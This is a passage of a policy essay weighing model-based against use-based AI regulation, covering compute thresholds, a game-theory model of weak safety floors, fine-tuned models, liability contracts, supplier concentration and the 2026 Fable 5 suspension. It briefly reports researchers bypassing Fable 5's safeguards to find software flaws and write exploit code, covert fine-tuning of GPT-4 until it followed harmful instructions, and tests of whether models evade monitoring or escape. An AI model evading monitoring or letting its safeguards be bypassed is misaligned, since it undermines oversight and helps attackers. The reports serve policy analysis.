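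The compute filter spares small firms because large training runs are expensive. If a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their rated speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, training with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. Newer chips do the same work for less money, but not so little that a developer would cross the threshold by accident.

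For the largest companies, however, one such run is a small expense. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $140 million run would be about 1.4% of that. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other models, which a threshold for a single model doesn't measure. Triggers based on a company's total research spending would count more of this spending.

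A filter also needs a way to correct its mistakes, and the EU's law provides a better one than California's. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, designate a model that falls below it, and accept evidence that a model above it poses no systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature, and no state official can add a capable model that falls below the 10^26 threshold.

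Sara Hooker (2024) was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Anthropic's disclosure supports her argument against California's fixed threshold. It is weaker evidence against the European arrangement, provided that the Commission uses its power to designate models. The Commission has to find those models first, and public estimates can't replace a legal duty to report, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

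### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could instead test for the abilities that worry them, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. A small model that passed a demanding hacking test would face strict rules even if it cost little to train. Such tests are the most direct basis for regulating dangerous capabilities, but they give results only after a model is at least partly trained. By then, someone could steal the model, or it could escape from a test.

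The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail with a simple prompt and succeed with better tools or more time to reason, so a developer that wanted a low score could run a weak test. Developers release far more fine-tuned versions than any agency could examine, so someone has to choose which to test, and training compute is one easy way to do that.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss as part of a voluntary scheme in which laboratories would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit on loss alone might encourage developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which could create safety problems of its own. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would test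 the finished model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and would also consider evidence of how much AI contributes to building new AI. Independent evaluators would have access inside the laboratories.

None of these tests would have found the fault in the sepsis alarm, which was dangerous because it did too little. Many of the errors that matter to hospitals and employers come from systems that perform poorly, and a trigger that selects models for unusual capability can miss those systems.

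### Counting users or the people affected

The number of users is a better trigger for rules aimed at those errors. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU also considers the number of registered business users when it decides whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk.

What a regulator counts makes a large difference. Epic's alarm had roughly 200 organisations as customers across its two versions, far below a threshold of 10,000 business users, and the patients are not its users. The customers for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied were also health systems, and most of the people it scored had probably never heard of it. For systems like these, a regulator would need to count the people whose care or job prospects the system affects.

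| Trigger | When officials can apply it | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | During design | GPT-4 | The sepsis alarm |
| Training compute above 10^25 | Before training ends | GPT-4 | Qwen3-235B |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | During or after training | A strong model trained cheaply | The sepsis alarm |
| 10,000 business users | After wide adoption | A popular online model | The sepsis alarm |
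| Number of people affected | After wide adoption | The sepsis alarm | A model its maker uses only internally |

Counting the people affected also has problems. The number is available only after many people have been exposed, although a vendor that signs up 50 hospitals could report the number of patients before switching the product on. A count also gives a film recommendation the same weight as a missed sepsis alert, so regulators would have to set lower thresholds for more serious uses. For example, a sepsis alarm might need an independent check once it covers ten thousand patients, while a film recommendation service could reach millions of people without one.

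## How model makers and application makers respond when only one is regulated

A rule may also change the behaviour of companies it doesn't cover. If firms that sell software to hospitals must meet a safety standard but the makers of the models inside that software do not, the model makers could leave more of the safety work to those firms.

Using game theory, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard for application makers alone can make the finished product less safe than no standard at all. Laufer's essay for Fast Company Middle East compares such a standard to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their quality controls because they know every restaurant will check.

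### The backfiring game

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both. The model maker then decides how much safety to build into the model, and the application maker decides how much to add. The two companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either walks away, neither earns anything.

A safer product earns more, but each company's costs rise with the square of its effort, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. In the simplest case, revenue equals safety and the companies split it equally. If the model maker contributes m and the application maker contributes a, then:

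safety = m + a

model maker's earnings = (m + a) ÷ 2 − m²

application maker's earnings = (m + a) ÷ 2 − a²

Without any rules, each extra unit of safety brings the application maker half a unit of revenue and costs it 2a. It stops adding safety when the two are equal, at a = 0.25, whatever the model maker has done. By the same reasoning, the model maker chooses m = 0.25. Total safety is therefore 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

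Now suppose the regulator requires the application maker to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, which is less than the companies already achieve. The model maker can compare two plans:

- **Contribute 0.25 as before.** The application maker adds 0.25, safety is 0.5, and the model maker earns 0.1875.
- **Contribute nothing.** The application maker would like to add only 0.25, but the law makes it add 0.4. It earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The model maker earns 0.2.

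The model maker does better by contributing nothing, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the floor, cutting back would leave the model maker with a less safe product to sell and less revenue to share, but the floor prevents most of that loss.

A model maker that contributes nothing earns half the floor. This is more than 0.1875 only if the floor is above 0.375, so floors below 0.375 change nothing and floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire.

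A floor above 0.5 cannot backfire, because any product that meets it is safer than the unregulated one. With a floor of 0.6, an application maker that did all the work would earn 0.3 and spend 0.36, so the model maker has to contribute about 0.05 to keep the application maker from losing money. If the floor is above 2, the companies cannot cover their costs and do not make the product.

| Floor | Model maker adds | Application maker adds | Safety | Model maker earns | Application maker earns |
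|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on the application maker | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 on the application maker | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 on the application maker | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the model maker | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the model maker and 1 on the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

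The last row shows the other main result, that regulating both companies can make both richer. They could have agreed to contribute 0.5 each, but without a law to bind them, neither could trust the other to do it. Once the model maker had contributed 0.5, the application maker could cut its own contribution to 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25.

However, a floor of 1 on the application maker alone produces the same safety. In this example, the model maker's floor instead changes who pays. It also lowers the total cost, because two moderate efforts are cheaper than one small and one very large effort. An application maker that earns nothing has little reason to enter the market, so the difference could matter a lot to small firms.

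Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, not just an equal one, although the range of harmful floors is narrower when the model maker's share is small. In a later version of the paper, the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and weak floors still backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both without regulation. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games, and some floors backfired even when the companies could choose the split after hearing the rules, but a floor on the model maker alone never did.

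A regulator has to know how safe products would be without the rule, which is difficult in practice. A cautious regulator might copy what good companies already do into a standard, which could set the minimum just below the unregulated level, where the game predicts the worst problems.

### A rival model in which weak rules do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one model maker sells to several competing application makers, and finds that a safety floor does not backfire. A floor below the level application makers would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher floor increases total investment in safety.

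The two analyses differ in how an application maker responds to a worse AI model. In the backfiring game, it adds 0.25 however good the model is, so it makes up the shortfall only if a legal floor requires it to. In Tsoy's analysis, application makers have a target for the finished product and make up the shortfall without being required to. A floor below that target therefore gives the model maker no new opportunity to cut back.

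How the maker of a hospital summariser responds to a fault in the underlying model could depend on the fault. If a new model started leaving out drug allergies, the application maker would probably notice and add a safeguard. But if the model had become slightly easier to trick with hidden instructions, the maker might run its usual tests, miss the problem and sell the product.

Tsoy also examines a minimum safety requirement for the model maker alone. Application makers cut their own safety investment when the model improves, but never by enough to reduce the total. This bears on the worry that upstream rules would let application makers neglect safety. Very strict rules can still drive the model maker out of the market.

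Even when regulation doesn't backfire, the model maker in Tsoy's analysis may invest too little in safety, because it pays the whole cost of a safer model and receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so his results apply better to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice than to a stolen model.

### Do buyers pay for safety?

The backfiring game assumes that safer products earn more. But *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* points out that buyers struggle to judge the quality of AI products, partly because they cannot easily predict how often a product's output will be made up. Some sellers also exaggerate. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", a claim the US Federal Trade Commission said was false.

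A weak rule is less likely to backfire if buyers cannot recognise safety. If they pay half as much for each unit of safety, each company contributes only 0.125, and safety without regulation is 0.25. The floor of 0.4 that did harm before would now raise safety to 0.4. A weak rule can discourage effort only if the market already rewards some effort, so the backfiring result is a poor argument against regulating products whose buyers have no idea how safe they are.

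The game also assumes that the model maker depends on revenue from the regulated product. OpenAI sells to many industries, so even with a safety floor for hospital software, it could still lose customers elsewhere if it neglected safety. The proof also requires both companies to get a share of the revenue, so it doesn't cover Alibaba, which gets none when a hospital downloads Qwen3-235B for free. In the simple game, a model maker with no share contributes nothing to safety even without regulation. Alibaba may have other reasons to make Qwen safe, such as its reputation, but the game leaves them out.

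### Why security is different

Both versions of the game measure safety with a single number. A summariser could score well by copying every diagnosis correctly even if it had no protection against a backdoor, and improving its accuracy would raise the score without making the backdoor less dangerous.

In the game, the application maker can also replace, at a cost, any effort that the model maker withdraws. This is realistic for some protections. For example, an application maker can limit which records a summariser may open. But it cannot go back and screen the training data, and it may be unable to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

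Suppose instead that a product is only as secure as the weaker of the two contributions. Without rules, each company still contributes 0.25, and security is 0.25. A floor of 0.4 on the finished product would force both companies to contribute 0.4, because the application maker could not comply alone and the model maker would lose its revenue if the product did not comply. Each would earn 0.04. A rule for application makers would then put pressure on the model maker instead of relieving it of responsibility, provided the model maker cared about losing the customer.

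That result depends on the regulator measuring security accurately. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor, so the model maker could stop screening its data and the product would still pass. Even a strict minimum standard would not prevent this, because it would apply only to faults that testers can find.

For security, the weakest assumptions are that the model maker's and application maker's efforts are interchangeable and that it can be measured accurately. They fail because nobody downstream of the model maker can do some of the necessary work or tell whether anyone has done it. This strengthens the case for duties on the model maker, such as keeping records of its training data, which inspectors can check directly. This reason has little to do with the backfiring theorem.

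### Little evidence of companies shifting the work

In the game, a model maker reduces its own safety work after a rule starts to bind its customers. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, lists methods for tracing responsibility across the AI supply chain as future work. These chains are hard to study because, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), companies often disclose little about which other firms they depend on.

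*Thinking Upstream* (2023) describes interviews in which developers near the start of the supply chain thought their work was too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, while those further along felt unequipped to fix the problems they inherited. This is indirect evidence that each company may be leaving the work to the others, but the interviews do not show that regulation caused these attitudes or that products became less safe.

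*Thinking Upstream* also describes how Nike responded after photographs in the early 1990s showed children sewing its shoes. Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, then accepted it under public pressure. The case shows that companies do try to pass responsibility to others in their supply chain, and that outsiders can make them take it back. But Nike was a famous buyer with the bargaining power to make demands of its suppliers. In AI, the supplier is the model maker, which is often the larger company, so a small firm selling software to hospitals may be unable to do the same.

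The EU could soon provide better evidence. From December 2027, companies selling AI for uses such as hiring will have security duties whether or not the makers of their models do. Researchers could compare how much model makers test their models before and after that date, especially models just below the systemic-risk threshold. The comparison would be imperfect because model makers also change their testing for other reasons.

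### When an application maker undoes the model maker's work

In the backfiring game, the application maker can add to a model's safety but never reduce it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning a model to improve its performance can make it less safe. A government that regulates only model makers could therefore approve a safe model that application makers later make dangerous.

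*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what governments could do about this. It covers anyone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it or adding software around it, but not companies that use a model unchanged.

Someone who modifies a model can remove its safeguards, sometimes without the model maker noticing. In one experiment cited by Williams and colleagues, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own online service until it followed harmful instructions. Modifying a model can also make it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving models after training, and most of these raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

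A fivefold gain would make Qwen3-235B perform like a model trained with 5 × (4.8 × 10^24) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The fine-tuning would use far too little computing power to make whoever did it a model maker under the Commission's guidelines. Developers now build many such techniques into their models before release, so the remaining gains may be smaller.

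Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models. They think people probably used some of these models to make fake pornographic images, but it is hard to prove which model produced an image. They compare three options for governments.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the firms that modify models | The regulator can stop a dangerous modification directly | Thousands of varied firms to supervise, many of them small |
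| Make model makers guard against dangerous modifications | Fewer and better-resourced companies to supervise | The regulator may have no power over the firm that made the modification |
| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Little new burden | Firms may ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove their case |

Regulating only application makers would cover very many companies. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A start-up might leave the market because it could not afford to comply, or ignore the law because it did not expect an inspection. It might also disable a safeguard by accident and be unable to detect this because it lacked the necessary access to the model.

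Under the second option, a model maker would test how far fine-tuning could weaken its safeguards or improve dangerous abilities, and leave a margin for such changes when deciding whether a model was safe to release. It could also check customers' identities, block some kinds of fine-tuning and watch for misuse. Several companies already do some of this. But a model maker might also ban useful modifications, store customers' conversations for longer than necessary, or set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself.

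Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now. Whenever a government regulates model makers, they would also have it require those companies to guard against dangerous modifications. They start with model makers because these companies are few and have money and expertise, and because this would avoid extending the law to thousands of other firms. They would add duties for firms that modify models only if serious harm continued.

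Those later duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the firm had knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards, or had some other reason to think its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The firm would then have to register with the regulator and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

This order makes sense for models behind an online interface, where the maker can see and restrict what customers do. It makes much less sense for published weights. Alibaba can test how easily fine-tuning removes Qwen's safeguards, but it cannot stop someone who has downloaded the model from removing them. Williams and colleagues accept that many upstream duties would be impractical for such models. They also assume that governments will regulate model makers, so their paper is better evidence about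 how to design those rules than about whether to have them.

### What contracts and documents can pass along

Companies can settle some of these matters between themselves. A contract may include an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses. It can also forbid risky modifications or require notice before an update. The model maker can give the application maker documents listing the faults it has found and the modifications it considers safe. Clear version numbers help a company work out whether a reported fault affects its product.

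An indemnity changes who pays for a failure, but not who can prevent it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers controlled by different participants, and argues that recording a downstream company as the owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. A contract might make a hospital's supplier pay for damage from a backdoor, but it would not help the supplier find the backdoor.

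Contracts can also remove the incentive to repair a shared fault. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 50 application makers an average of $1,000 a year, and the model maker could fix it for $10,000. The repair would save the group $50,000 in the first year. If their contracts leave every loss with the application makers, the model maker saves nothing by fixing the flaw, and no single customer would spend $10,000 to save $1,000. Tsoy finds the same problem in his economic model, where customers would collectively pay for a safer AI model but negotiate their fees one at a time. If the model maker had to bear a quarter of the losses, or $12,500 a year, it would save money by making the repair.

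Deployers, too, can check less when liability is weak. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a market in which each deployer's checks help the others by producing shared tools and knowledge. In that model, deployers that bear almost none of the losses from a failure stop checking and rely on the others' checks.

The patient is not a party to any of these contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide a loss between the model's provider and its deployer but does nothing for the person harmed. It adds that the person who approves the final step may be liable when the designer of the faulty component is not. A doctor who signs off a bad summary could be in that position.

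The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help some patients. It makes manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable, so an injured person need not prove carelessness. Companies cannot use a contract to escape that liability. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must still generally show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

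Information also tends to pass only between parties that have a direct contract, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues (2023) call the "accountability horizon". If a model maker warns an application maker about a fault, a hospital using the application learns of it only if the application maker passes the warning on. Legal duties to share documentation, such as those in Articles 25 and 53 of the AI Act, can help information about known faults reach the companies that need it, but they don't help with faults the model maker has never looked for.

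## How each approach concentrates dependence and power

Rules for models and rules for uses can also change how many suppliers a hospital or bank has to choose from, and who can cut it off. The term "concentration" covers three problems here. Many organisations may rely on a few suppliers, so that one failure disrupts them all. A supplier may have market power, meaning it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. A government may have leverage, because an order to one company affects everyone who depends on that company.

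These problems don't always occur together. The Brussels hospital relies on Qwen3-235B, but Alibaba can't charge the hospital more because it already has a free copy. Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis alarm rely on Epic and would also find it hard to leave. The US government has leverage over Anthropic even though Anthropic has strong competitors.

### Which suppliers banks rely on

The best figures on supplier concentration come from finance. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked British financial firms to name their AI suppliers. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of mentions, up from 18% two years earlier. For cloud computing, the top three accounted for 73%. Because the survey counted mentions, it doesn't measure how much firms spent or how much losing a supplier would disrupt them. The Bank of England planned another edition for 2026.

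The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a smaller survey that a group of industry members ran among their professional contacts. It suggested that firms have few alternatives, especially for models and computing power. This evidence is informal, but it is consistent with the larger survey. The group was most concerned about services whose disruption could threaten a firm's soundness or the stability of the financial system.

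The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also warned about relying on a few critical suppliers that are hard to replace. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that new companies were offering more flexible options and competition in hardware had grown, but that global technology companies also controlled more of the supply chain. A bank might therefore have more models to choose from but still depend on the same few cloud companies to host most of them.

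Hospitals keep no comparable registers, but ASTP's figures on predictive AI suggest that American hospitals also rely heavily on their records vendors, often for narrow tools.

### CrowdStrike and the AI outages

One of the most damaging failures of a shared supplier involved security software, not general-purpose AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

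That small share included many airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Researchers later examined internet scans of 2,232 American hospitals and found disrupted services at 759, about a third. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's share of all computers would have been a very poor guide to how many essential services depended on it.

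Outages at AI companies have been milder so far. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring tool that overloaded the systems managing its servers. ChatGPT and the interface that application makers use were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's processors. At the worst point, about a third of ChatGPT requests and about a quarter of requests from application makers' products failed. The problems lasted for much of the working day.

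An AI company can usually end an outage by repairing its own servers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of computers. Also, few essential services depended on a language model in 2024 or 2025.

Model-based rules could make such failures rarer by requiring the makers of widely used models to release updates to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike began to do after the crash. Use-based rules could instead require each hospital to show that it can work without the model. Hospitals would need that ability anyway, since no rule will prevent every outage.

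Use-based rules can also make it harder to change suppliers. If a regulator has approved a summariser built on one model, replacing the model may require a new approval. The AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the application maker planned and documented in the first one, because they do not count as substantial modifications. A company could therefore have the summariser assessed with two models from the start, but it would have to pay for testing both.

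### Do rules for models protect the largest companies?

Jeremy Howard and David Sacks fear that strict rules for models would give big companies an advantage over small ones. Some compliance costs are nearly the same for companies of any size. A small developer might need much the same security team and outside testers as a large one, but it has less revenue to pay for them.

How much this matters depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about chip rental, training with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Suppose tests, security and paperwork cost any developer $2 million.

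| Training compute | Cost of the training run | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 1.4% |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 14% |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 143% |

The $2 million figure is only illustrative, and the true shares would be lower because developers also pay for staff and failed experiments. But a threshold like California's would hardly affect who can compete, while applying the same duties to every general-purpose model could drive small developers out. The European Parliament's 2023 draft, which imposed a security duty on every foundation model, carried more of that risk than the final Act does.

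Developers that publish their weights may earn nothing from the copies and can't recall them, so some would probably stop publishing if the law made them responsible for every later use. The Brussels hospital would then have fewer models to run on its own server, and might have to buy online access from one of the large companies. The AI Act's open-source exemption mostly avoids this for models below the upper threshold.

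### What rules for uses cost

Use-based rules have fixed costs too. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that, under the Commission's draft AI Act, a company selling a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 having the system checked. A company without a quality management system, meaning a set of procedures for controlling and documenting its work, would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it.

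The set-up cost is the same whether the company sells one product or many:

| Cost per high-risk system | Company with one system | Company with 50 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and checks | €9,000–14,500 | €9,000–14,500 |
| Share of setting up quality management | €193,000–330,000 | €3,860–6,600 |
| Total | €202,000–344,500 | €12,860–21,100 |

A start-up selling one tool to rank job applicants could therefore pay about 16 times as much per product as a large software company. A start-up making medical devices would have a smaller disadvantage, because device law already requires quality management. These figures are forecasts based on the first draft of the law, and critics of the draft disagreed about whether typical companies would face the set-up cost.

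Hospitals and other deployers also differ in size. A large teaching hospital can test a summariser on its own patients' notes and compare several models, but a small rural hospital may have nobody to do this. A rule requiring local tests therefore gives the small hospital a reason to buy whatever its records vendor has already tested. ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI.

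Certification could also steer application makers towards a few models. The FDA has proposed letting model makers voluntarily submit files about their models. If only the large companies did so, device makers would find it easier to get products certified using those companies' models. A use-based rule would then strengthen the largest model makers, even though it places no duties on them.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

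The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some evidence about how customers behave when a law makes them answerable for their suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites that used outside vendors for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors than before. Concentration among the vendors had risen by 17%, because sites were more likely to drop the small ones, and Google and Facebook had gained relative to the rest.

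The researchers measured concentration by squaring each vendor's market share and adding the results. If four vendors had shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index would be 3,000. If their shares moved to 48%, 30%, 15% and 7%, it would rise to 3,478, a noticeable increase of about 16%, though the same four vendors would still be competing.

The increase had disappeared by the end of 2018 for most kinds of vendor, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. In another study, Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found larger effects among 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new arrivals fell by half.

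These results support the claim that use-based rules can push customers towards large suppliers, at least for a while. They are less informative about model-based rules, because the GDPR affected millions of organisations and a high compute threshold affects only a handful. Hospitals change suppliers much more slowly than websites, which can switch advertising vendors in minutes, so any shift towards large vendors of clinical AI would probably be more gradual and take longer to reverse.

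### Exempting small companies

Exemptions can remove much of the disadvantage. The AI Act gives small companies simpler documentation, lower assessment fees and lower maximum fines, and it lets the very smallest simplify their quality management. If the start-up in the table above had no set-up cost, its bill would fall from at least €202,000 to at most €14,500. In California, the $500 million revenue floor exempts a new company from the heaviest duties even if it trains a very large model.

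But a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous when a small company made the alarm. Small companies may have to meet the full standard anyway because their large customers demand it. And a company near the size limit has a reason not to grow. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms stayed just below 50 employees, the size at which a set of labour laws began to apply.

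For high-risk uses, lowering the cost of complying would be safer than lowering the standard. A health ministry could pay for a shared set of test records so that start-ups would not have to assemble their own. Exempting small developers makes more sense for rules on general-purpose models, where the main concern is a dangerous ability that few of them can produce.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

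On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Gizmodo, it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

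The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claim that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

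The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law applies, because a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model itself. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

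The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. By then it had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the power to reimpose the controls.

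One department cut off users around the world by sending a letter. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The withdrawal probably did limited harm to users, mainly because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Few hospitals or banks could have built anything important on it. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that products set to adopt the newest model automatically might stop working. It also advised companies to check their contracts, validation procedures and sector rules before switching to another model. If hospitals had been using the model for two years, those checks could have taken longer than the 19-day withdrawal.

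### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The other dispute began over a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes its history. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use another law to force it to supply the model.

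On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Treasury, the health department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies soon cut off access. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the FDA, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

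The formal designations followed in early March. They used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Judge suspends the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge rules the measures unlawful | |
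| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The Washington court, considering the other statute, found that it was the defence secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request for a rehearing was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

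Until then, contractors have to work out what the surviving designation means for them. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

### Orders that reach every user

One order used export controls and the other used procurement law, neither of which was written to regulate AI models, so a government that rejects model-based regulation can still act against a model or its maker. A law regulating models could add to that power, but it could also limit it by requiring evidence, published reasons, notice and a quick appeal. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want such a statutory process. It would help only if lawmakers also stopped officials from using the older laws to bypass it.

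The ability to stop a model everywhere at once is also valuable. If Fable 5 really had given criminals a new weapon, waiting several weeks for consultation could have been disastrous. An emergency power that expired after, say, 14 days unless a court or an independent panel renewed it would allow fast action without leaving users dependent on one official. The law could also let hospitals keep using a model while they switched to another, unless that use was itself dangerous.

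This leverage depends heavily on where a model runs. Anthropic ran Fable 5 as an online service and could switch it off within hours. But Lin found that the company had no way to see, change or shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's own systems. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove them.

Use-based rules spread power among more officials. A Belgian health regulator that barred Qwen from hospitals would have no say over the same model in a Belgian bank. A single regulator still has considerable power when a narrow product is widely used. A regulator that withdrew approval from Epic's sepsis alarm could affect 731 hospitals.

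Suppliers have leverage as well as governments, because their terms bind every customer that needs their product. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military. Even ordinary safeguards can restrict what a government agency does with a model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners found a solution.

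### Second suppliers and other backups

Having a second supplier ready protects against outages, but much less so if both suppliers rely on the same cloud company. Suppose each of two AI services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a quarter of each service's downtime comes from a shared cloud company, both are down together for about 22 hours. This has already happened on a smaller scale, when Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

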